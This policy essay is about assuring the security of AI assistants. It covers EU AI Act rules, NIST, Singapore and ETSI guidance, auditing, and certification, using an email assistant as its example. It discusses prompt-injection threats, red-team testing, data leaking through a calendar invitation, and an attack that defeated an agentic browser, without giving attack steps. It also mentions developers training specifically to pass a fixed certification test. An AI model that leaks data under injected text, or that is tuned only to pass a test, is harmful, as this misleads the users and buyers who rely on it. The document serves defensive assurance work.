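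Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a security property. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, a high-risk system must withstand outsiders who try, without permission, to change what it is used for, what it produces or how well it works. The measures must be appropriate to the circumstances and risks, which leaves the required level of security open. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Nolte and colleagues, identifies shortcomings in these provisions and aims to inform the benchmarks and measurement methods that Article 15 calls for.

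The duty covers only high-risk systems, which include recruitment software that scores CVs but not ordinary email assistants. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the law's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

By then, technical standards are supposed to define "appropriate" more precisely. Systems that conform to an official harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the law. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. It covers how a company organises its work, not whether attacks on the product succeed. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* suggests yes-or-no evidence of compliance, such as whether the company has completed and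 recorded robustness test reports, a check it would pass even if half the attacks in a report had succeeded.

NIST's initiative, launched in February 2026, supports voluntary guidelines, open protocols for agents, and research on agent identity and security evaluation. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy focused on attacks on agents. The draft, open for comment until 18 December, should at least help different testers use the same terms. Although NIST's agent standards are voluntary, the law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects them to influence procurement requirements and the actions of supervisors.

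Singapore's starter kit is the most practical of these documents for someone about to run a test. It drew on tests by over 30 companies and recommends testing the application's output as a whole, then its components. IMDA rejects a universal pass mark and lets each organisation set its own threshold. It also doesn't recommend a public benchmark for data leakage, because sensitive data differs between applications, so the email assistant's developer would have to plant test files in its own system. The first version concentrates on applications that generate text and leaves agents largely to future editions, so a developer could follow it carefully and still overlook the calendar.

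OWASP's lists are useful for finding gaps in a threat model. The 2025 edition of its Top 10 for LLM applications puts prompt injection first. ETSI refers readers to a larger OWASP guide, the AI Exchange, under 10 of its 13 principles, but does not require them to follow it. Having a countermeasure for every item on a list doesn't show that any of the countermeasures work.

### Who can check a claim

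The developer can examine the source code, configuration, logs and results of failed tests, but also has the most to gain from a favourable result. A customer can test the assistant while it is connected to the customer's own mailboxes, folders and calendar, a setup the developer can't easily reproduce. This requires test accounts, contractual permission to attack them, records of tool calls, and notice before the model changes. ETSI requires the organisation operating a system to test it before deployment and recommends that the developer share its findings. But without the source code, a customer can't confirm that every route out of the system passes through the permission check.

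An independent auditor with enough access can confirm a developer's security claims. The auditor of the email assistant would need the code for the permission check and the labels, the network settings that block other connections, a copy of the assistant to attack, and every red-team report, including unfavorable ones. The auditor also has to check that customers run the audited version, for example by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that change when a file changes. ETSI requires developers to release hashes for model components that they make available to others, but this doesn't help with a model rented over the internet, because the renter has no file to compare.

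Access alone doesn't make an auditor independent, because the developer usually pays for the audit and may choose someone lenient. The contract should at least let the auditor correct a misleading public summary of the findings.

An audit of the model's maker might examine how the company trains and tests models, protects them from theft and handles incidents. It would not cover the email assistant's system prompt, tools, permissions or list of approved addresses, which belong to a different company. However thorough the audit, the assistant could still leak a contract in a calendar invitation. The assistant's developer may also use the model without the filters that the auditors saw in use. The audit can support narrower premises in the assurance case, for example that the provider announces model changes and keeps customers' cached text separate.

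### For and against certification

A certificate would spare each customer the cost of an audit. A dentist's office that wants an email assistant can't hire a red team, and 500 such offices shouldn't each have to examine the same code. Certification also gives developers a commercial reason to do dull work such as restricting permissions and rehearsing a shutdown. A certifier who sees many products might notice a control that one developer has overlooked. ETSI has already published a companion document on assessing conformance with its standard.

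The main objection to certification is that attacks change faster than certificates. If Atlas had been certified for a year after its December 2025 update, BioShocking would have defeated it halfway through that year, and the certificate would have remained valid for four months after the browser was discontinued. A fixed certification test also gives developers an incentive to train specifically for it. Certification can delay repairs if a company holds back a security update because it would require a new assessment. Buyers may also take the label to mean that the product is secure, when it may mean only that the company has an incident plan.

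These objections are strongest when the certificate covers the model's resistance to injected text. They are weaker for an incident process or a permission check outside the model, since neither depends on which attacks are current. Certifying those parts seems worthwhile if the certificate specifies the release, the security property and the threat model, and lapses when the developer adds a tool that can send data. Developers could release urgent fixes immediately and have them assessed afterwards.

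A dated test report on the model is less misleading than a certificate, and the developer should issue a new report whenever the model changes or a much stronger attacker becomes available. A dentist's office may not understand the report, but an insurer or a software reseller with many such clients could employ someone who does.
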